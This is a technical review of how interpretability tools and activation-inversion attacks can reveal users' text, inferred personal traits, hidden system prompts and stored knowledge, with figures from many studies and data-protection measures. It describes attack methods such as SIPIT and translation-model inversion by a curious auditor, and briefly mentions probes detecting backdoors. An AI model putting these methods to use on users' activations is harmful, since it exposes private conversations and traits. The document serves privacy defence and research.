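# Unintended Disclosure by Interpretability Tools: What Probing an AI Model Can Reveal and How to Limit It

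## What interpretability tools read and what counts as unintended disclosure

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as an effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing looks only at outputs. Developers use interpretability tools to search for faults that testing may miss, such as a concealed objective or a planted trigger for harmful behaviour. The tools read the numbers a model computes while processing text.

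Those numbers can contain much more than evidence of a particular fault, including parts of the text, clues to who wrote it, and facts from the model's training data. Unintended disclosure occurs when someone reads the numbers for one purpose and learns something else, for instance about a user.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list for every position in the text. The list for one position at one layer is called an activation (many papers say "hidden state") and usually has thousands of entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so nobody can read an activation by looking up what each entry stands for.

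Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. Leaving out a scaling step, Barez and colleagues write this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms what is already there. Material from the start of a message can therefore persist in an activation taken at its end, and some of it may be a leftover that no later layer uses.

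Models also learn more than their task seems to require. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) studied this in several image and language models. A classifier trained only to tell gender from photographs of faces also learned to recognise race, including races absent from its training data, and the identities of individuals. For some tasks, censoring the unwanted attributes could not prevent this. Such representations are probably even more useful in a language model, because information about who is writing and why helps predict the next token.

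### Probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, which the analyst chooses in advance. Suppose the property is whether a text concerns explosives. The analyst runs the model on texts that do and texts that do not, labels the activations, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b. For a new activation h, a linear probe computes the score

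w·h + b

A linear probe computes a single score from an activation h by multiplying each entry of h by its weight, adding up the products, and then adding a constant b. It raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but gives more false alarms.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry the property, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn against drawing that inference. The distinction matters little for privacy, because a probe that recovers a user's religion reveals it to the analyst whether or not the model uses it. A probe can also detect more than its label describes. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers fitted a probe to pairs of prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe separated inputs that set off a hidden backdoor from ordinary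 inputs almost perfectly, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour had appeared in the data used to fit it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a chosen property. It is a network with two parts. The encoder converts an activation h into a longer list z, often two to sixteen times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

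‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, weighted by λ. Each entry of z is a "feature" with its own direction in the decoder, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

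Nothing in that formula requires the features to be understandable to a person, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress that produced features for postal reform, for tax cuts for the wealthy, and for "A person named Katie or Kathryn". Another, trained on general text, had a feature for the symptoms of meningitis. No analyst had asked for any of these features. Their names are only hypotheses, since a name may describe something that merely tends to accompany what the feature responds to.

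Verbalizers are language models that turn another model's activations into sentences. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, developed one because a probe outputs only a single number or token, which limits what it can capture. Their decoder answers open-ended questions about an activation. *LatentQA* led to the activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on about a million examples. The analyst writes a prompt containing the layer number, placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The software adds the target model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders, and the oracle answers in words. Part of its training was to predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received, which in effect trained it to recover nearby text.

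A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic. The method keeps the autoencoder's round trip but puts English in the middle:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers copy out one activation h. In most of their NLAs for Claude, it comes from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
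2. A copy of the target model, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. Another copy, cut off after the chosen layer, reads only the description and produces a reconstructed activation ĥ. This is the activation reconstructor.
4. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor improves by ordinary regression. The verbalizer improves by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a small loss.

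The loss by itself would not penalise gibberish that the reconstructor could decode, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying far from the style of those summaries.

To report how well the round trip works they use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

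FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no improvement on the constant guess. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error of the constant guess. The score compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether a description's claims are true. Šekrst and Geld stress that a description can contain enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. NLAs do confabulate, producing specific and plausible statements that are false.

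### Who fixes the question

Peng and colleagues distinguish between concepts that are inputs to an analysis and concepts that are outputs. The analyst names an input concept and checks whether it is present, but doesn't know an output concept until the tool returns it. This distinction helps to order the tools by who sets the question, from narrow to broad, as follows.

| Tool | What comes out for each reading | Who fixes the question |
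|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One score | The analyst, before training the probe |
| Activation oracle | An answer in words | The analyst, at the time of reading |
| SAE | A list of active features, often dozens | Nobody; training determines which features exist |
| NLA | Up to about 500 tokens of free description | Nobody |

The order describes typical use, but an analyst can use a tool more narrowly or more broadly than its place in the order suggests. A monitor that watches only one SAE feature is about as narrow as a probe. In one of their audits, Karvonen and colleagues gave the activation oracle a fixed request to describe what was happening in the text. This made it a broad scan, in which a tool reports whatever it finds instead of checking for a property chosen in advance.

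A broad scan returns things that nobody asked about because of the NLA's training objective. Training rewards the verbalizer for whatever helps to rebuild the activation, and no term in the loss measures relevance to the analyst's problem. If a user's occupation accounts for part of the activation, a description that mentions it will tend to reconstruct the activation better than one that leaves it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs' descriptions include traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, when these can be inferred from the context. The descriptions sometimes also quote whole sentences of the input.

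These tools are useful largely because they can reveal things no one thought to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions showed that it had represented the user as Russian from early on. The researchers found it hard to imagine what question would have led them to this. Because a broad scan does not filter for relevance, it can find unsuspected faults in a model and also expose unsuspected facts about a person.

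An analyst who already has a specific question may gain little from the extra breadth of SAEs. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison over 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They also mention more favourable later results, but they defend SAEs as a way to discover unknown concepts. When the concept is already known, the tool that discloses least is often accurate enough.

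### Disclosure beyond the purpose

Unintended disclosure is information a tool reveals beyond the purpose for which someone ran it. The definition depends on that purpose, not on how sensitive the information is. The engineers tracing the language fault needed to know that a user's first language was Russian, but the same finding would be an unintended disclosure in a check for computer viruses.

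An interpretability tool can produce far more text than its purpose requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an NLA description for each token, and had an automated grader look for signs of this in the descriptions. The transcripts included real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. The measurement needed only a yes or no for each transcript, but at up to 500 tokens per description, the tool could produce 25,000 tokens of text per transcript, and any of that text might concern the user.

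If the stated purpose of a scan is "to understand the model", nothing falls outside it, so no disclosure counts as unintended under this definition. The definition works only if someone states, before the scan, a purpose narrow enough to exclude some disclosures.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classify privacy incidents involving language models partly by whether the victims are users or bystanders whose data is public or available to feed to a model. Interpretability tools put both groups at risk. Users expose both what they type, which may include details about other people, and what a model can infer from it. People who appear in the training data may never have used the model.

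Unintended disclosure can also harm developers. Pan and colleagues tested whether their decoder could uncover hidden system prompts, the instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Karvonen and colleagues used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. Here the property was a secret word that the model hints at but never states. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Similar methods might reveal a company's confidential instructions or its mistakes in preparing data.

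The model itself may also be an affected party, if its interests count. Keeping some of its internal states private could conceivably be one of those interests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts" and recommends NLAs for finding things that the model "knows but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld warn against taking the tool's output as evidence about whether a model has interests, because training supplied the verbalizer's vocabulary for describing itself but never checked its sentences for truth. Their warning leaves open whether a model could have interests on other grounds.

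The information can also reach the analyst by different routes. Suppose a verbalizer reports that a user named Alice comes from Peru. Alice may have written this in her message, in which case the tool has recovered text. Researchers call the deliberate reconstruction of the input "inversion", and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that it succeeds at least in part. Alice may instead have mentioned only a holiday and a dish, and the model represented her as Peruvian on that basis. Deducing a trait that the person did not state is called "attribute inference". Or Alice may be a public figure whose nationality the model learned in training, in which case the tool has extracted stored knowledge.

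The sentence about Peru looks the same in every case. Its content may not come from the target model, since a verbalizer can recover a name from the activation and supply the rest from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters on questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared a verbalizer, which received activations, to the same underlying language model given only the original text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64% correct. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68% and the verbalizer 61%. A correct answer to such questions therefore does not prove that the tool read anything the target model had stored.

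An experiment can isolate stored knowledge if the prompt does not contain the answer and the verbalizer has never learned it. Karvonen and colleagues, following a design by Li and colleagues, trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as favourite food and country of origin. They then gave each model a prompt containing only a name and asked about the person's attributes using an oracle that had not been trained on the biographies. Accuracy was about 14% for the openly available models, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These rates are low, but the oracle did recover some information from the models' weights.

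What can be done after a disclosure depends on its route. Deleting a conversation and its activations removes recovered text and the traits inferred from it, but knowledge stored in the model remains, and another prompt may bring it out again.

### Accident and attack

Mireshghallah and Li define the "data viewer" in an incident as whoever gains access to the revealed data, "maliciously or by accident". Both happen with interpretability tools. An analyst looking for deception may come across information about a user's illness without wanting it, and may have a duty to protect it. An intruder who has copied the activations may read the same activation with the same software, but choose the tool and the question in order to find that information.

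Barez and colleagues call interpretability methods "inherently dual-use". They are mainly concerned with attackers who study a model's safeguards to get around them, but the description also fits privacy. Outsiders can obtain or train these tools. Anthropic has released its training code and finished NLAs for several open models. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters in 10 GPU-hours, and the main training of an NLA for a model with 27 billion took a day and a half on sixteen GPUs. Attackers mostly lack the activations, but some deployments expose those too. In model partitioning, which Song and Shmatikov examined, one party computes the early layers and sends the result to another, on the assumption that it reveals little.

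A safeguard against one kind of viewer may not work against the other. Filtering personal details out of a tool's output limits what an authorised analyst sees, but an intruder who has the raw activations can run a tool without the filter. Strict control over who can copy activations hinders the intruder but doesn't change what the analyst sees.

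## Recovering a user's text from activations

Recent work shows that activations usually preserve the wording of a user's text. Researchers had often assumed that nobody could recover the exact text, because attention blends information from many positions and other steps in a transformer discard part of what they receive. How much of the text someone can recover depends on which activations they hold and on whether they can also use the model.

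### Why different prompts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. Mathematicians call a function injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. Write s and s′ for two prompts, θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and r(s; θ) for the final activation at the last token. The theorem then reads

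s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

It holds with probability one under these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes it exactly. Common components such as softmax and the GELU activation function qualify, but a function with a sharp corner does not.
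- The starting parameters come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof begins with two fixed prompts and the squared distance between their activations:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This distance, g, is zero exactly when the prompts collide. Because the model's components are real-analytic, g is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, and a random draw of parameters lands on it with probability zero. One choice of parameters that separates the prompts is enough to show that g is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, a network that passes that token through separates them. If they differ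 earlier, an attention head can copy the first mismatched token into the last position. A randomly initialised model therefore maps any two given prompts to different activations with probability one, and since there are only finitely many prompts, this holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training almost surely doesn't move the parameters to a collision, where two different prompts produce the same activations. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible parameters, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. The same argument applies to every later step.

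Two different texts can produce identical activations if someone designs the model that way. If two tokens have the same embedding (the list of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer), swapping one for the other doesn't change the activations. An engineer could also make two positions indistinguishable by giving them the same positional embedding and tuning the other weights to hide the difference.

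Real models also depart from the theorem's assumptions. Computers round numbers, and developers usually train large models with optimisers such as Adam, which the theorem does not include, so tests on trained models are important evidence. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered over 343 billion per model. Rounding the weights of several models to four or eight bits did not produce any either.

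### From a guarantee to an algorithm

The same researchers used the result to develop SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. It recovers the tokens from left to right, because the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "a", "b" and "c", and the hidden prompt is "a b". The attacker runs the model on each token and compares the results with the stored activation for the first position. Only "a" matches. The attacker then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c", compares the results with the stored activation for the second position, and finds that "a b" matches, which recovers the prompt in at most six trials.

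For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, SIPIT needs at most T × |V| trials. That is about 2.6 million for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, compared with roughly 10^102 possible prompts of that length. It usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt. SIPIT also recovered every 10-token test prompt from four-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

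The theorem implies that the last activation alone identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from it. The algorithm is fast because it can confirm the first token before it looks for the second. An attacker with only the last activation can't check tokens one at a time, so an exhaustive search must try whole prompts. The theorem also guarantees only that different prompts produce different activations. It doesn't guarantee that a nearly correct guess will produce a nearly correct activation, so it gives the attacker no basis for refining a guess. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. However, someone who has the weights and already suspects a particular message can confirm it from a single activation by running the model on that message once and checking whether the result matches.

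### The safety auditor as a possible adversary

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studies adversaries who have authorized access to activations and do their assigned job correctly, but try to learn more from the data than they should. One example is an outside auditor who reads activations for safety checks, secretly stores them, and later reconstructs the prompts. Another is a server in collaborative inference, a form of model partitioning in which the user's device computes the early layers.

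Researchers built two attacks for an adversary who has the model's weights. In Embedding Recovery, the attacker starts with a blank embedding for each position, runs the embeddings through the early layers, and measures how far the results are from the stored activations. The attacker then uses gradient descent to adjust the embeddings and reduce that distance. Finally, the attacker replaces each embedding with the vocabulary token whose embedding is most similar.

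Embedding Recovery works best on early layers. On 479 short prompts to Llama 2 7B, it recovered 53% of the prompts exactly from layer 2 but only 6% from layer 8, where the gradients became enormous. Token Basis Selection, the attack for deeper layers, represents each embedding as a weighted mix of basis vectors computed from the model's embedding table. It then adjusts the weights within bounds, which keeps the gradients stable. It recovered 48% of the prompts exactly from layer 8, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from the last layer.

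To test recovery of long prompts, the researchers used activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. They took the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets, two medical and two on coding. They scored the results with token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. A perfect score is 100. With the best settings, the average was about 97 to 98 on the medical datasets and 92 to 95 on the coding ones. One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens scored 86.88.

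The attack made at least one error when recovering each of these long prompts. In one, it returned "boyfriend" for "friend", and elsewhere it inserted stray symbols. Such mistakes do little to protect a patient, because a reader can still follow the account of the symptoms.

### Inversion without the weights

An outside auditor may not have the target model's weights, and Dong and colleagues study this case. Because many models are derived from public ones, Dong and colleagues first tried to identify the public model the target came from, adjust it to imitate the target, and run Token Basis Selection on the imitation. This worked poorly, with token F1 no higher than 43.

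Their other method treats activations as a foreign language. The attacker runs their own texts through the target model, collects the activations, and trains a translation model on the pairs of activations and text. The translation model then turns a victim's activations into text. An auditor who trains probes already collects activations this way, so they would need little additional access to carry out the attack.

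On short prompts similar to its training data, the translation model scored 96.87 and recovered 61% of the prompts exactly. On inputs of about 1,000 tokens, it scored 81.6. It still worked on a larger target model, scoring 90.75 on mental-health prompts to Llama 3.3 70B. But the method depends heavily on suitable training texts. After training on general conversations, it produced nothing meaningful from coding prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model. Its mistakes are also harder to notice, because it writes fluently and may leave out whole sentences. None of the simple defences tested stopped it without badly damaging the target model.

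### How far the numbers carry

Other studies confirm that inversion works but also show how much recovery rates depend on the test. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the last layer of GPT-2 with 10-token prompts from web pages. Exact recovery rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when their attack considered more candidate tokens, so most of the earlier failures came from considering too few. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a similar attack by a server that holds the full model and receives a user's activations.

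Recovery also depends on the type of text. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), the same attack recovered every token of clinical notes written to a template, but only about 65% of the tokens in computer code and 63% in Wikipedia text. A high score on formulaic notes is therefore a poor predictor of how well the attack would work on ordinary conversation. Still, across the results, someone who has a full set of activations and can run the model can often recover most of the text.

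### Text that passes through during training

Activations can also expose text while a model is learning from it. In decentralized training, several parties each compute some of the layers, called a stage, and pass the activations to the next party. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025), the attacker ran the third of six stages while a customer fine-tuned a model on private data. The attacker lacked the current weights of the earlier layers but had the public version of the model. The attacker ran Wikipedia text through the public version, trained an attack model to turn the resulting activations back into text, and used the attack model on the activations arriving from the customer. The method works because fine-tuning changes the activations of early layers only slightly.

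The private data included artificial personal records. The attack recovered 62% of e-mail addresses and 42% of phone numbers exactly when the victim was Bloom 7B, and 42% and 16% when it was Llama 3 8B. It mostly failed to recover long irregular strings such as Bitcoin addresses, but it almost always recovered birthdays. For comparison, Dai and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models true details from a record and asked for the e-mail address. This worked at most 18% of the time. The attack failed almost completely on the two larger models when the attack model had a different architecture from the victim.

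### What a single activation gives away

Analysts often read activations at only a few positions. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a trained decoder can recover from a single activation, taken at the last token. They trained a small adapter to convert the activation into inputs for an ordinary language model, which then writes out the text. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, training the adapter took seven hours on two GPUs.

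The method recovered roughly half of the individual words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. Performance collapsed when the researchers trained with activations from unrelated passages, so the language model was not merely guessing plausible sentences. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages. The recovered text matched the topic much better than the exact words. For 256-token passages, word overlap was only 0.30, but the topic score was at least 0.68 on the same scale.

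The method often recovered the general medical picture in short clinical summaries, a type of text absent from the training data, but it invented some details, including an implausible body mass index. A single activation therefore reveals a message's topic more reliably than its details, though for a patient the topic alone may be sensitive.

### Comparing levels of access

The tools in the previous section reveal different amounts of information from the activations they read. Someone who sees only a tool's output has less information for recovering a user's text than someone who has the activations.

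| What the viewer holds | What can come back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every position of a layer | Nearly all of the text, sometimes exactly | Needs the weights, or activations from texts of the viewer's choice |
| One activation | The topic and some of the wording | Detail fades as the text gets longer |
| All SAE features with their values | An approximate activation, and whatever that yields | The error in the SAE's reconstruction |
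| A verbalizer's text | Topics and occasional quotations | Short output, and some invented quotations |
| One probe score | None of the wording | A single number |

Anyone who has an SAE's decoder can turn a full list of features back into an approximate activation. The experiments described above used the original activations, so their figures do not apply to these approximations. SIPIT tolerates only small errors, but the translation model of Dong and colleagues still produced text that somewhat resembled the original after they set 70% of an activation's entries to zero. An SAE's output may therefore be less private than it looks. A list of only the names of the strongest features discloses much less.

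Verbalizers can reveal text without any attack, as NLAs do when they quote the input. An NLA cannot copy everything, because its descriptions are shorter than the texts it was trained on, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that more intensive training could make copying more common.

The 500-token limit protects long documents better than short secrets, because a brief message or a phone number fits within it. The limit also applies to each description separately, so each additional position an analyst reads is another chance to see the user's text quoted.

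Asking a narrow question does not always prevent a tool from trying to recover a user's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained activation oracles, first having them reproduce up to 50 tokens of preceding text. In one evaluation, some of these oracles, after two or three million training examples, ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

A single probe score reveals the property that the probe detects but almost nothing about the prompt's wording. A score stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, far too few to distinguish all possible prompts. Scores from many probes reveal more, because each score from a linear probe with known weights gives one equation for the entries of the activation. A handful of scores leaves an activation with 4,096 entries almost entirely undetermined, but exact scores from 4,096 independent probes are enough to recover it.

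### What this means for stored activations

An auditor who is already allowed to read the transcripts learns nothing new from inversion. The risk arises when a company shares activations more widely than the text or keeps them longer. For example, it might give an auditor activations without transcripts to protect users, or delete old conversations but keep the activations for research. In both cases, someone may still be able to recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the data-protection duties that apply to the prompt should also apply to them.

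An activation log therefore needs at least the same access controls and deletion dates as the conversations it came from. Text has to be redacted before the model processes it, because removing a name from the transcript afterwards doesn't change the activations. Temporary stores need the same precautions, such as the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps while generating a reply. Nikolaou and colleagues list a leak of such a cache as one way an attacker could obtain the data SIPIT needs.

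Operators can avoid much of the risk by computing a probe's score while the model runs and then discarding the activation, but then nobody can later apply a new probe to the same conversation. Keeping activations from only scattered positions is a compromise that offers less protection. SIPIT relies on an unbroken sequence, which scattered positions don't provide, but a decoder like that of Zhao and colleagues needs only one activation to recover the topic.

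## Reading users' personal traits from a model's activations

Activations can reveal a user's age, gender or social class even if the user never mentioned it. This inference works very well on artificial conversations and much less well on real ones. Research has often failed to distinguish whether the model holds a belief about the user, meaning a representation that consistently affects its answers, from whether an analyst can learn the user's actual trait from the activations, which matters most for privacy. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because the model's belief may be false and an analyst may learn the true trait from clues the model never uses.

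### Probes trained on role-played conversations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B. They wanted to make chatbots more transparent and designed a dashboard to go with the probes.

Training a probe requires conversations with known labels. The researchers told two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, to play users with a given trait, and labeled each conversation with that trait. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait.

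The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For a reading probe, they add an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and the probe reads the activation at the point where the model is about to name the trait. A control probe reads the activation at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added. It is called a control probe because researchers use it to steer the model. They add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations to make the model treat the user as, for example, older.

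The reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and the control probes were 91% to 96% accurate. The control probes better indicate what someone could learn from stored activations, because using a reading probe requires running the model again with the extra sentence. Chen, Wu and colleagues later reported similar directions for user traits in several other open chatbots (*What Kind of User Are You?*).

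Fernanda Viégas, one of the researchers, asked in a talk whether the probe had captured an attribute of the user or only of the user's words (Viégas, 2024). For example, if a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy.

### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the probes' accuracy the words alone could explain. The method compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is what simple inputs, such as word counts, already predict. The ceiling is the most that the full input could predict. The gap between them is the headroom:

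floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Here T is the trait, O the simple inputs and I the full input. Var(T) measures how much the trait varies across users, and E[Var(T | O)] is the variation that remains, on average, for someone who knows O. Garg then calculates the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / headroom

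A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a value of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. For categorical traits, Garg used accuracy as the score. The ceiling for the user traits was impossible to estimate, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible score.

As a baseline, Garg trained a classifier on the words, word pairs and short character strings in the role-played conversations, without using a language model or its activations. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the probes.

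| Trait | Most common answer | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scored below the classifier's estimate. For gender, the reading probe gained about 2 points out of a possible 8. Because so little gain is possible, small differences in accuracy change U a lot, so Garg relies on the raw comparison.

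The role-played users' own messages contained the clues, since a classifier that saw only those messages did about as well. The classifier partly learned the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user's traits. The role-players wrote the conversations to reflect each trait, so the label was visible in the text. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait.

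The same method supports some other probes. Probes trained to distinguish true from false statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained and tested in the same way was at chance. Garg gives no comparable figure for user-trait probes trained on one model's conversations and tested on the other's. That test would have been more informative than measuring accuracy on a mixture of both.

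A probe that is right 95% of the time still discloses the user's trait to an analyst, but an analyst with the text of these conversations could have learned it without an interpretability tool.

### Names, jobs and tastes

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes mainly on 2,500 artificial prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different traits, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to tell the user apart from other people. The researchers then tested the probes on prompts whose only clue to these traits was a name, a job or a preference.

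On Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes separated last names more common among Black Americans from those more common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984. In the three larger models, gender readings for 50 US occupations had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.87 with the actual share of women in each occupation, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Readings of social class followed wages less closely, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.70.

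A word-counting classifier trained on statements like "I'm a woman" would have little basis for guessing the gender of a nurse or of someone called Connor. These results are therefore better evidence that the model itself connects such clues with user traits than the role-played conversations are. Steering also supports this. When the researchers pushed activations along the race direction, the model's guess about where the user's parents came from shifted between Nigeria and France. This shows that the direction can affect answers, but not how much it affects them in ordinary conversations.

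The study provides much less evidence about what an analyst could learn about a particular person, because its labels were statistics about groups, such as the usual gender of people with a given name. If the reading for a nurse reflects the share of nurses who are women, it will be wrong about male nurses. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also caution that results from artificial prompts may not carry over to real users.

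In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) examined how stereotypes change such readings. They criticised the role-played data of Chen and colleagues because the model that wrote the conversations conveyed the trait mostly through stereotypes. They built their 14,000 conversations from fixed templates, which let them control what users stated about themselves and which topics came up. Their probes could also return "no information".

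In some simulated conversations, the user did not mention race but asked about food, drinks or hobbies stereotypically associated with Asian people. The probe on Gemma 2 9B classified these users as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and zero. But when the simulated users asked directly about their own traits, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. An analyst who reads the activations can therefore find an inference about the user that the model's replies would not reveal.

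When users stated their gender but then discussed topics stereotypical of another gender, the probe on Llama identified the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

### Testing readings against the model's answers

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, developed a test that distinguishes a model's belief about a user from the truth. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "revealed belief" as the user trait that a model's answers imply. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. The researchers used another language model to judge which trait each answer implied.

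They used revealed beliefs to build training data:

1. They listed 80 kinds of trait, such as marital status and how often the user exercises.
2. For each trait, language models wrote system messages that revealed it and user questions whose answers depended on it.
3. The researchers kept only the pairs for which the target model's answers reflected the trait. This left about 79,000 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 110,000 for the 70B version.
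4. They trained a LatentQA decoder, the kind of verbalizer that answers questions about activations, to report the trait. It received activations only from the user's question, so it could not simply read the system message.

The researchers tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who reported their own demographic details. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched the participant's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so an analyst using it would learn the model's assumption about a user's gender more reliably than the user's actual gender.

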